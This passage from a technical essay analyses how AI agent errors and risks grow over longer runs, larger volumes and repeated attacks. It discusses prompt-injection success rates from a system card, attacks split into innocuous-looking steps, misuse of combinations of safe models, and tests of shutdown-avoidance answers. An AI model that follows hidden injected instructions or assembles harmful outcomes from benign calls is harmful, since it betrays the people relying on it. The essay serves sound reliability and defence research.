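Ishmam and Marino adapted the idea to web agents. A stronger model finds the first mistake in a failed run and rewrites the agent's reasoning, notes and actions from that point on. Agents trained this way scored about 5.5 to 10.7 percentage points higher on a web benchmark than agents trained by other methods, including plain imitation of the stronger model. The gain can't be attributed to the new training situations alone, because the method also matches the agent's writing style and gives more weight to reasoning that affects the action.

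No training method can remove the quadratic growth in every environment. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, even for a learner that can consult the expert throughout a fixed number of practice runs. Some situations never come up during these runs, so the learner has no information about the right action in them or what each action would lead to. In the worst environments, a learner that reaches such a situation can't recover. Linear growth therefore depends on whether the environment allows recovery as well as on the quality of the training.

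### When length matters less, and when it matters more

Foster and colleagues show that under some conditions the loss from imitation doesn't grow with the length of the task at all. The learner has to train with the logarithmic loss, which rewards giving high probability to the expert's actions and is also standard for language models. The expert's policy must be among those the learner could represent, the total payoff of a run must have a fixed limit, and the learner must use the same parameters at every step. The loss from imitating a deterministic expert is then at most proportional to

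R × log(number of candidate policies) / (number of demonstrated runs)

and T doesn't appear. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, performance relative to the expert did not get worse as the task got longer. If the possible payoff grows with the length of the run, the loss can grow linearly for a deterministic expert and quadratically for one that acts at random.

This result is encouraging for people who train agents, but it concerns how many demonstrations a learner needs. A tester who has only a finished model and its error rate ε on correct histories can't use it to improve the RTε bound, which Foster and colleagues note is tight even for environments with three states.

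Errors can grow much faster when actions are continuous, as with a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) presents tasks where an imitator's error in use is exponentially larger than its error on the expert's data, even though the effects of small disturbances to the physical system die away quickly. The result applies when both expert and imitator are smooth and deterministic. The demonstrations fit two possible systems, and no such imitator can follow the expert closely while keeping both stable. A deviation that grew by 10% per step would be about seven times as large after 20 steps and nearly 14,000 times as large after 100.

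The first-error argument helps little here because a continuous action is almost never exactly right, so there is no initial error-free stretch. Simchowitz and colleagues found that, in their examples, imitators could avoid the problem by committing to several actions at a time or by using more complex kinds of randomness. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also help.

Language-model agents are usually closer to the discrete case because they choose among tokens and tool calls. A payment request, for example, either contains the right account number or doesn't. The exponential result is more relevant to agents that control machinery through numerical settings. A summary that an agent keeps rewriting may fall in between, since each version could pass a judge while moving a little further from the original.

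### When errors lead to more errors

The theorems cover the worst case after a first error, so experiments are needed to find out what models actually do. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* used a deliberately simple task. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best Qwen3 or Gemma3 model tested, which has 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

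To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Any fall in accuracy therefore came from new mistakes.

With a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, but larger models lost less, and those with more than 200 billion parameters remained nearly perfect. Planting errors in the history reduced accuracy further, even in the largest models, and more errors caused a larger drop. The paper calls this effect *self-conditioning* and suggests that it comes from training models to produce likely continuations of a text, since a history full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them. A teacher-forced test would miss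 the effect because it gives the model a correct history at every step.

Reasoning before answering did remove the effect in this task. Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when all were right. One possible reason is that their reinforcement learning rewarded them for succeeding at the task, not for producing likely continuations. Another is that the software removed earlier reasoning from the history, and the new reasoning didn't refer back to previous answers.

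Other remedies were less reliable. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped, but this task needs nothing older than the last total, so the remedy may not work for tasks that do. Telling models to recheck their earlier work helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the rechecking filled up their context and made them fail sooner.

An old error can also persist without causing any new ones. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) describes a test in which a small Qwen3 model with reasoning turned off processed 400 records per run and numbered each one. It made no numbering errors in 20 runs, or 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one number in the model's history. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never corrected it. When the software stated the true count before every message, the model returned to the right number within two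 steps each time. For an invoice assistant, this suggests keeping running totals in ordinary software and supplying them to the model at each call.

Serval also inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, and the same model then lost count in all 20 runs. The chance of a first counting error was about 0.7% per step, but 63% of all the numbers were wrong. If no run had recovered, that first-error rate would have made about 65% of them wrong, so nearly all the wrong numbers came after a run's first error. The 3/n rule, generously treating the 8,000 earlier error-free steps as independent, would have put the error rate below 0.04%, but adding irrelevant text to the prompt made that bound useless.

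### Failed and misdirected tool calls

A failed tool call usually returns an error message that could help the agent do better. *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) tested the overall effect of failed actions and their error messages in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Runs without failed actions succeeded 40.1% of the time, compared with 6.7% of runs in which failed actions and their messages took up at least 40% of the history. Hard tasks could explain much of that gap, since they cause more failed actions and are less likely to be completed.

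The researchers therefore paused runs partway through and inserted one to three failed actions with their error messages, without changing the simulated house or the number of remaining actions. For comparison, they inserted neutral turns of the same length.

| Turns inserted | Change in success from failed turns | Change in success from neutral turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.3 to −4.7 points | −0.9 to −2.3 points |
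| 2 | −5.7 to −6.0 points | −3.0 to −3.8 points |
| 3 | −8.2 to −8.8 points | −5.6 to −5.9 points |

The failures themselves lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 points beyond the effect of a longer history. This is much smaller than the raw gap between runs with and without failures. Wang and colleagues also report lower success after errors for several larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on mathematics and image tasks. Those comparisons don't control for difficulty, so they can't show how much of the drop came from the history.

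Part of the harm may come from models copying their own earlier calls. Gumaan studied six very small models, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, just after a tool call had failed. The probability of the failed call, among four candidate actions, rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 once the call and its error message were in the context. Most of the increase remained when a neutral acknowledgement replaced the error message, so the call's text was the main cause. Replacing the call's text with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. An instruction not to repeat the call didn't help.

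Simply deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because it restored the context that had produced the mistake, but it did not change task success. In the household tasks, however, Wang and colleagues found that deleting one failed turn raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points. The best way to clean up a history therefore probably depends on the model and the task.

Some wrong calls produce no error message. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) intercepted the first tool call in a run and changed one argument to a valid but wrong value, such as Manchester instead of London, so the agent received a normal-looking weather report for the wrong city. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%, a net loss of nearly half of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded. The true effect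 may be larger, because some models rarely executed a tool call successfully in this setup. In runs where all the calls executed without errors, the increase was 44.7 points, although selecting runs by what happened after the change can bias that comparison.

These were older models using simulated tools, and they failed often even without planted errors, partly because the scaffold didn't give them the tools' parameter names. Still, the invoice assistant could make the same kind of mistake with a valid number that belongs to the wrong supplier.

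### How often agents recover

Agents correct many of their own errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs. Without outside help, agents resolved 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks. Recoveries typically came within two or three steps, but the slowest took 78. The recovery rate also depended on the model. In the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%.

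Suppose the invoice assistant recovered from errors at the average desktop rate, making two faulty calls before each recovery, and that every call after an unresolved error failed. It would make about 0.12 faulty calls per invoice, roughly halfway between the 0.02 for isolated errors and the 0.21 for errors that always spread. In longer runs, unresolved errors would cause a growing share of the faulty calls, so the total could still grow almost quadratically until most runs had gone wrong. Recovery rates are therefore more useful to the company if testers also report how long errors last and how many never get fixed.

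Recovering from only some errors may not be enough to complete a task. Duan and colleagues found that agents completed 60.0% of tasks in which they recovered from every error, but only 18.0% when they recovered from some and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Easier tasks probably make both recovery and completion more likely, which would account for part of the difference.

### When people react to the system

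Even an assistant that never makes a mistake can change its own future inputs, because people adapt to it. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term *performative prediction* in 2020 for models whose use changes the data they later receive. They proved that, for well-behaved loss functions, repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the data are not too sensitive to changes in the model.

Suppliers might learn which invoice layouts get paid fastest, and fraudsters might learn which changes of bank details go through without a query. Employees might stop checking scans before uploading them. The first-error argument doesn't cover these changes, because the inputs can drift away from the test distribution while every output is still correct. The company would have to keep drawing new test cases after release for as long as people's behaviour continues to change.

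## How fast does risk grow with longer runs, more runs and repeated attempts?

A test is usually much smaller than the use that follows it. The company might give its invoice assistant longer jobs, such as closing the accounts for a quarter, or extend it to subsidiaries and go from 500 invoices a month to 50,000. A fraudster whose first false invoice fails can send another. Tasks, inputs and attacks differ greatly in how likely they are to cause a failure, so the simplest extrapolation, 1 − (1 − ε)^N, is often wrong. That formula assumes that faults are independent and occur at a constant rate.

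### Longer runs

The most widely used data on long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each agent's *50% time horizon*, the length of task at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. METR measures length by the time a human expert needs, and the agent is typically several times faster. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the results.

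Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for how success falls with length. The *hazard rate* is the chance of failing in the next small stretch of a task, given no failure so far. If it is constant, success declines exponentially, like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample. The 50% horizon, H, is then the agent's half-life:

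P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−t/H)

If a long task consists of many steps, each with the same independent chance of ending the attempt, the hazard is constant and doubling the task's length squares the chance of success. The formula is the same as for independent calls, except that length is measured in minutes of human work instead of calls.

If the hazard is constant, the task length at which success falls to p is H × ln(p)/ln(0.5), where H is the 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first data, these horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise, and found that the exponential curve fitted the data about as well as METR's more complex one. Human results fitted less well. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, which under a constant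 hazard implies about 6% at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time at that length.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, dropped the hypothesis. Gus Hamilton had refitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, which has one more parameter, k, that lets the hazard change during a task:

P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−(t/H)^k)

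With k = 1 the hazard is constant, and with k below 1 it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Newer models had lower hazards throughout the task, but their k was similar to that of older models.

The two formulas have different implications for an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours:

| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
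|---|---|---|
| Success on a 1-hour task | 93% | 84% |
| Success on a 20-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% |
| Longest task with 90% success | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes |
| Longest task with 99% success | 9 minutes | half a minute |

A falling hazard implies a higher success rate than a constant one on very long tasks but a lower rate on short tasks, which matters when they have to be reliable. Raising the success rate from 99% to 99.9% requires cutting the task's length by a factor of 10 under a constant hazard and by a factor of 46 with k = 0.6. If these curves applied to invoices that take a clerk nine minutes each, the assistant would fail on about five of 500 invoices under a constant hazard and about 27 with k = 0.6.

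We can't tell from the data which curve is right at this end. METR uses a third curve, the log-logistic, which fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long, or roughly 10 minutes instead of half a minute in the example. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible in advance, but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

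### Long tasks and hard tasks

METR's curves compare tasks of different lengths and don't follow the risk from hour to hour within one run, so a falling hazard doesn't necessarily mean that agents become more reliable as they get further into a task. Ord noted in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would also produce a falling hazard, even if the hazard on each task were constant.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 10 hours on the rest. It succeeds on 72% of one-hour tasks. Extrapolating from that figure with a constant hazard gives a success rate of less than 4% at 10 hours, but the true rate is 25%. The true rate is higher because nearly all the successes at 10 hours are on the easier tasks, not because the agent becomes safer during a run.

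Repeated runs suggest that much of the variation in success is between tasks. METR reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found the same pattern across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. All of a system's runs on a task had the same result 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent and success depended only on the system and the task's length.

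A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that each task of that length has a 50% chance of success on every run. To find out whether the assistant can close its quarterly accounts, the company would learn more from several trial runs on last quarter's accounts than from the horizon. Retrying a failed task also helps less than it would if attempts were independent. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, retries could raise the share completed from about half to about two-thirds, because the remaining third failed every time.

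Difficulty also rises unevenly with task length. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rose with length among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes. Outside that range, it rose roughly with the logarithm of the length. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller gain than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Many office tasks take between 2 and 30 minutes, so the time a clerk needs for an invoice may be little help in predicting the assistant's chance of failing on it.

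### The latest horizons

METR's measurements have become less certain as agents have improved. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's task suite had few tasks that long, and for many of them METR had only estimated how long people would need. METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

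In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports METR's findings that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a model's 50% horizon is 40 hours, its 99% horizon would be about 35 minutes under a constant hazard and about two minutes with k = 0.6.

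The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves, which an operator needs to know when deciding how long a task to delegate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

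All these curves measure failure to complete a task, which is different from harm. The harm rate could be far below the failure rate, because an assistant that gets stuck on an invoice before paying anyone has failed but may have done no harm. It could also be higher. If the scoring program checks only the payment, it will count a run as a success even when the assistant also emails the supplier's bank details to a stranger. Hazard models would be just as usable for harm, but someone would have to record when harmful actions happen in runs of different lengths.

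### More runs

Processing more invoices is different from doing a longer task. METR likewise would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. If the invoices are independent draws from one distribution and the assistant handles each one afresh, the expected number of faulty invoices grows in proportion to the total. The chance of at least one faulty invoice in N is then exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^N, where ε is the chance that any given invoice is faulty. But ε may depend mostly on rare inputs that never came up in the test.

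In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate how bad those inputs will be. They start from a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one sampled output for that query shows a given behaviour. This is more informative than whether a single output shows the behaviour, because a query that has produced only harmless outputs so far may still have an elicitation probability of 0.1% or 1%.

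The method looks at the highest elicitation probabilities in a test and extrapolates how they would grow in a larger sample. It first converts each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century, describes how the upper tail of such scores behaves. For one broad family of distributions, the share of queries above a high score falls exponentially, so its logarithm follows a straight line:

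ln(share of queries with a score above ψ) = aψ + b

Here a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n queries, they set the share to 1/n and solve for ψ. Converting the score back to a probability gives a power law:

−ln(pₙ) = C × n^(−c)

where pₙ is the forecast for the worst query among n, c = −1/a and C = e^(b/a). An invented example shows how quickly this can grow. Suppose −ln p for the worst query halves each time the number of queries rises tenfold:

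| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Chance that the worst query produces the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 1.25 | 29% |

A test with 1,000 queries and one output for each would very probably miss the fault. Yet among 100,000 queries, at least one would probably trigger it more than a quarter of the time. For the company, that query could be an invoice in an unusual layout from a supplier who sends one every month.

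Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries per substance and measured the probability that each of four Anthropic models, two of them without safety training, would give a specific harmful answer. This took little compute because they could calculate the probability from the model's token probabilities instead of sampling repeatedly.

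Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, based on a sample of 900, were within a factor of 10 of the true value in 86% of cases. For comparison, 900 queries without a fault would give an upper bound of 0.33% on the fault rate by the 3/n rule, which allows for 300 faults in 90,000 queries. Across all test sizes, including some with only 100 queries, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of 10. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by a wide margin.

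The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The method underestimated the worst query's probability 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, did so 72% of the time, evidently because the typical query is a poor guide to the worst one.

The forecasts also worked for more ordinary use. Jones and colleagues gave a model 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up an assistant for a particular business, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no prompt in the test had pushed that probability above one half, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. But answers to multiple-choice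 questions may not match what an agent does with real tools.

The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution and that users don't adapt to the model. Both assumptions are doubtful for an agent. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage, and developers have since extended this to replaying whole conversations. The forecasts also depend on only ten data points, and the largest extrapolation that Jones and colleagues checked was about a thousandfold. Testers who applied the method to whole runs would have to repeat each one many times to estimate its elicitation probability, because a harmful run can take many forms and depends on what the tools return.

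### Measuring a rate that is too low to count

Developers sometimes want to know the failure rate on a single prompt, for example to check whether further training has made a known fault rarer. The rarer the fault, the more outputs they need to estimate its rate by counting. For the same relative precision, a rate of one in 100,000 takes 100 times as many outputs as a rate of one in 1,000.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) avoids most of this work by measuring the fault in an altered model where it is common. The method requires two versions of the model, from before and after safety training. The difference between their token probabilities shows the direction in which the training pushed the model. Software can then push the model the opposite way, past the earlier version, until the fault appears often.

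The second step is to choose how much to amplify. Too little amplification produces no faults to count, and too much makes nearly every output faulty, so the rate stops rising steadily. ALE finds a suitable amount without labelled outputs by measuring how far the altered model's output distribution has moved from the earlier version's.

At that point, testers label one batch of about 1,000 outputs. Their count gives the fault rate P*. The token probabilities of the faulty outputs also show how quickly the rate is changing there. If the logarithm of the rate follows a straight line, the rate d steps back towards the safer model is

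P = P* × e^(−sd)

where s is the slope. In one example, the model had to write code that compares two secret values without leaking information through its running time. At the chosen point, 124 of 1,024 outputs had the fault, or about 12%. The safety-trained model was 5.5 steps away. With an invented slope of 1.5 per step, its rate would be about three in 100,000. Small errors in the slope matter over this distance: a slope of 1.35 would more than double the estimate.

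Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 such estimates with direct counts, which in some cases took hundreds of thousands of outputs. At rates as low as a few in 100,000, 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three of the count. For longer pieces of code, the worst underestimate they list was about eightfold and the worst overestimate fivefold. An alternative calculation from the same batches reweights each faulty output by how likely the original model was to write it. Its result was sometimes too low by a factor of more than 70, when the altered model rarely produced the kinds of fault the original model made.

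The evidence so far comes from one 8-billion-parameter model, tested with fixed prompts and short pieces of code. The method also needs full access to both versions' token probabilities, which a company that rents a model usually doesn't have. A developer could use it to check whether training had made a particular mistake in payment requests rarer, but not to estimate how often the mistake occurs across a varied stream of invoices or in runs whose later inputs depend on tools.

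### Failures too rare to test for

Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in 1993 that testing cannot establish the reliability demanded of life-critical software, such as aircraft controls. A typical requirement was less than one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, which is more than 300,000 years for one copy of the software, or more than 300 years for 1,000 copies running side by side.

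Redundancy doesn't make very low failure rates easy to verify. If two separately written programs each failed once in 30,000 hours and their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Testers could measure the individual rates within a few years. But Butler and Finelli pointed out that nobody could confirm the independence by experiment at such low rates, because that would require counting the joint failures.

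Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, using probabilities for what observers should believe. Suppose that, before testing, every failure rate seems equally plausible. After a period t without failures, the probability of getting through a further period s without one is

t / (t + s)

After any failure-free period, there is thus an even chance of a failure within the next period of the same length. For the invoice assistant, 3,000 clean test calls give about a 23% chance that all 10,000 calls in the first month will be clean. The figure depends on the starting beliefs. Someone with good reasons to expect a very low failure rate would be more optimistic, but those reasons would have to come from outside the test.

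The forecasts of Jones and colleagues and the ALE estimates go beyond what direct counting can show by assuming that a fitted line continues past the range of the data. Both teams checked this assumption against direct measurements, but only at rates they could still measure. No such check is feasible for a failure rate of one in a billion runs, so the argument would rest on the assumption alone. A company that needs this level of safety has to limit what the agent can do, for example by capping payments in ordinary software.

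### Repeated attempts

An attacker can try again after a failure. The main threat of this kind to agents is *prompt injection*, in which an outsider hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an invoice, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, gives attack success rates by number of attempts on a benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks.

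| Model | Success with one attempt | Success within 15 attempts | Within 15 attempts if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

The risk grows quickly with the number of attempts, but more slowly than it would if every attempt had the same independent chance. Rounding can't explain the difference, because even if the single-attempt risk for Opus 5 were 0.15%, the risk over 15 independent attempts would be 2.2%.

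The gap appears because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose the average success rate is 1% per attempt. If every scenario has this rate, 100 attempts produce at least one success in 63% of scenarios. If instead attacks always succeed in one scenario in 100 and never in the others, the share is 1% however many attempts the attacker makes. Most real cases lie in between. For any mixture of fixed success rates, the average chance of at least one success in k attempts is no higher than the formula gives for the average rate.

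Anthropic's other tests show how much two cases with the same average success rate can differ. An attacker made up to 200 attempts in each scenario, and the testers recorded the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. The figures are for Opus 5 with reasoning turned on and no added safeguards.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Share expected if all attempts were alike |
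|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 (33%) | 67% |
| Graphical interface | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 (7%) | 66% |
| Web browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 (9%) | 31% |

Attempts succeeded almost equally often in coding and on the graphical interface. In coding, the successes were spread over a third of the scenarios, but on the interface they all came from one of 14 scenarios, where about one attempt in 13 succeeded. An attacker who happened to target that scenario would have had an even chance of at least one success after nine attempts, compared with about 130 attempts at the average rate across all 14. With so few scenarios, the share that are vulnerable is very uncertain.

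Concentration can also leave a much weaker model with scenarios in which no attempt succeeds. For Opus 4.8, 7.14% of attempts on the graphical interface succeeded, but half of the 14 scenarios withstood all 200 attempts. If each attempt had succeeded independently at that rate, the chance of at least one success in a scenario would have passed 50% by the tenth attempt, and a success within 200 would have been almost certain.

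It is useful for the operator to know which scenarios are weak. If the invoice assistant resists hidden instructions everywhere except in scanned attachments, an average over all channels understates the danger to a company that receives many scans. An operator who sees only the average would also miss a cheap remedy, sending scans to a person.

The mixture argument assumes that each scenario's success rate stays fixed across attempts. An attacker who learns from failures can therefore succeed more often than the formula predicts from the first attempt.

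Anthropic's tests with up to 200 attempts use an attacker that improves. In the coding test, the attacker had practised on earlier models in the same scenarios, and in the graphical interface test, it trained directly against the test cases. Anthropic considers this harsher than real conditions, because outsiders usually don't know the details of a deployment and repeated attempts raise the risk of detection. That seems right for a single company's private assistant, but less so for a widely sold product, because attackers can buy a copy and practise on it unobserved.

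One attack can also affect many runs. Anthropic notes that a single malicious web page or shared document can affect every agent that reads it. A malicious document in the company's store of supplier contracts could compromise nearly all of that month's 500 invoices.

Added safeguards reduced the measured rates substantially. In the browser test, Anthropic combined a filter on what the agent reads with another on what it does, and none of the 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 with reasoning on succeeded. If these attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate per attempt would be 0.23%. But each scenario was attacked 10 times, and attempts on the same scenario are closely related, so it is safer to count scenarios. With no successes in 129 scenarios, the upper bound is 2.3% on the share of similar scenarios in which at least one of 10 such attempts would succeed. This bound doesn't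 cover more than 10 attempts per scenario or a better attacker.

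## Can calls that are each harmless add up to a harmful run?

Suppose a manager asks the company's assistant to update the contact list on its website for suppliers. The assistant's first call requests an extract from the staff database. The second turns the extract into a table and saves it as a file. The third publishes the file on the website. All three steps are routine, and the assistant has permission for each. But the table includes home addresses and salaries, which the company's privacy rules forbid sending outside the company.

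A judge that checks each call for a wrong figure, name or tool request finds nothing. The per-call error rate could be zero here, so the union bound would put the risk of a faulty run at zero even if every such run broke the privacy rules.

People can also build such sequences on purpose. *AgentHazard* (2026) pairs each harmful goal with a series of steps that each look legitimate. When the model Qwen3-Coder ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 73.63% of these attacks succeeded.

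### Combinations of capabilities

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes the problem mathematically. A system has a set of capabilities, such as reading staff records or publishing a file. Rules specify which capabilities together make others possible, and a rule applies only when all its preconditions are present. The *closure* of a set of capabilities is everything the system can eventually reach from it. It is calculated by starting with the set and repeatedly adding the result of every rule that applies, until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

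The smallest example has two capabilities, u₁ and u₂, a forbidden result f, and one rule: u₁ and u₂ together produce f. Then

closure of {u₁} = {u₁}

closure of {u₂} = {u₂}

closure of {u₁, u₂} = {u₁, u₂, f}

An agent with only u₁ is safe, and so is an agent with only u₂, but together they can reach f. In the company, u₁ could be access to staff records, u₂ the right to publish on the supplier website, and f staff data appearing there. This can't happen if every rule has a single precondition, because anything two sets can reach together can then be reached from one of them alone.

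The theorem is correct and elementary. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new and that security researchers have studied combinations of privileges for decades. In a follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), Spera shows that the framework is equivalent to a simple logic whose rules all have the form "if p and q, then r".

The theorem also concerns what a system can reach, not how likely it is to get there. An assistant that can read staff records and publish files counts as unsafe whether it leaks data in one run in ten or one in a billion. Spera found rules with several preconditions in 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks that used multiple tools. This suggests such rules are common, but nearly all of them could be harmless, as when booking a flight requires both a price and a visa check.

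Sufficiently strict rules for individual components also hold for combinations of them, so Spera goes too far in concluding that checking components one by one can never guarantee the safety of the whole. For example, if no agent may publish anything outside the company, no group of agents can leak staff data by publishing it. But that rule also prevents anyone from automating the supplier website.

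The closure is quick to calculate. For each rule, software counts the missing preconditions, lowers the count whenever one appears and applies the rule when the count reaches zero. The work grows with n + mk, for n capabilities and m rules with at most k preconditions each. A system with 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules of up to four preconditions would need about 21,000 elementary steps. If the closure contains nothing forbidden, the harm is impossible however often the model errs. This guarantee is stronger than any statistical bound, but it holds only if whoever writes the list of rules leaves none out.

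Two of the paper's other theorems are wrong, but the main result doesn't depend on them. A new capability can add more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it, although Spera claims that capabilities have diminishing returns. In the example above, u₂ adds one item on its own but two, itself and f, when u₁ is already present. Spera also wrongly claims that checking whether an unsafe set is minimal, meaning that removing any one member would make it safe, belongs to a class of problems with no known fast solution. The check takes only one closure calculation for the full set and one for each possible removal, or 21 for a set of 20 capabilities. Listing *all* the minimal unsafe sets can be slow, because there may be exponentially many.

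Combinations of models can do harm in a similar way. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, studied a malicious user who gives the difficult but harmless parts of a task to a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but harmful parts to a less capable model that is more willing to comply. In a test that asked for programs with deliberate security flaws, the best pair succeeded 43% of the time, while neither of its models succeeded more than 3% of the time alone.

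The percentages are a poor guide to current systems, because the models date from 2023 and 2024 and another language model graded the results. The weaker model's outputs were also harmful, but every call to the capable model was harmless. A per-call guarantee for the capable model could therefore be perfect without limiting what its outputs help someone do elsewhere.

### Accidents without a failed component

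Safety engineers knew about this problem long before language models. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson of MIT describes accidents in which every component works as specified. One example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Most likely, the legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, and the software interpreted it as touchdown and shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still well above the ground. Engineers expected the sensors to produce such signals, and the software followed its written requirements, which didn't mention them.

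Leveson treats reliability and safety as separate properties. Reliable components can interact dangerously, and a system with unreliable components can be safe if their failures leave it in a harmless state. An invoice assistant that often stops and asks for help is unreliable but may never lose money.

In Leveson's account, safety depends on constraints on the whole system, and accidents happen when nothing enforces one of those constraints. The lander's engines had to keep running until touchdown, and the company's personal data must stay inside the company. The extraction, formatting and publishing steps can all work perfectly without any of them enforcing the constraint on personal data, so making each step more accurate wouldn't help.

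### Giving the check a memory

A good reply to the staff-records case is that the third call *was* faulty. Publishing a table is usually fine, but publishing one that came from the staff database two steps earlier is not. A judge that had access to the whole run could have labelled the call as faulty. On this view, the problem was the judge's lack of memory, and per-call guarantees can still hold if the judge has a record of the earlier calls.

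The rules that allow this are *safety properties*, which *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines as rules that a run can break only at an identifiable point, after which nothing can repair the violation. The privacy rule is a safety property because no later step can undo the publication.

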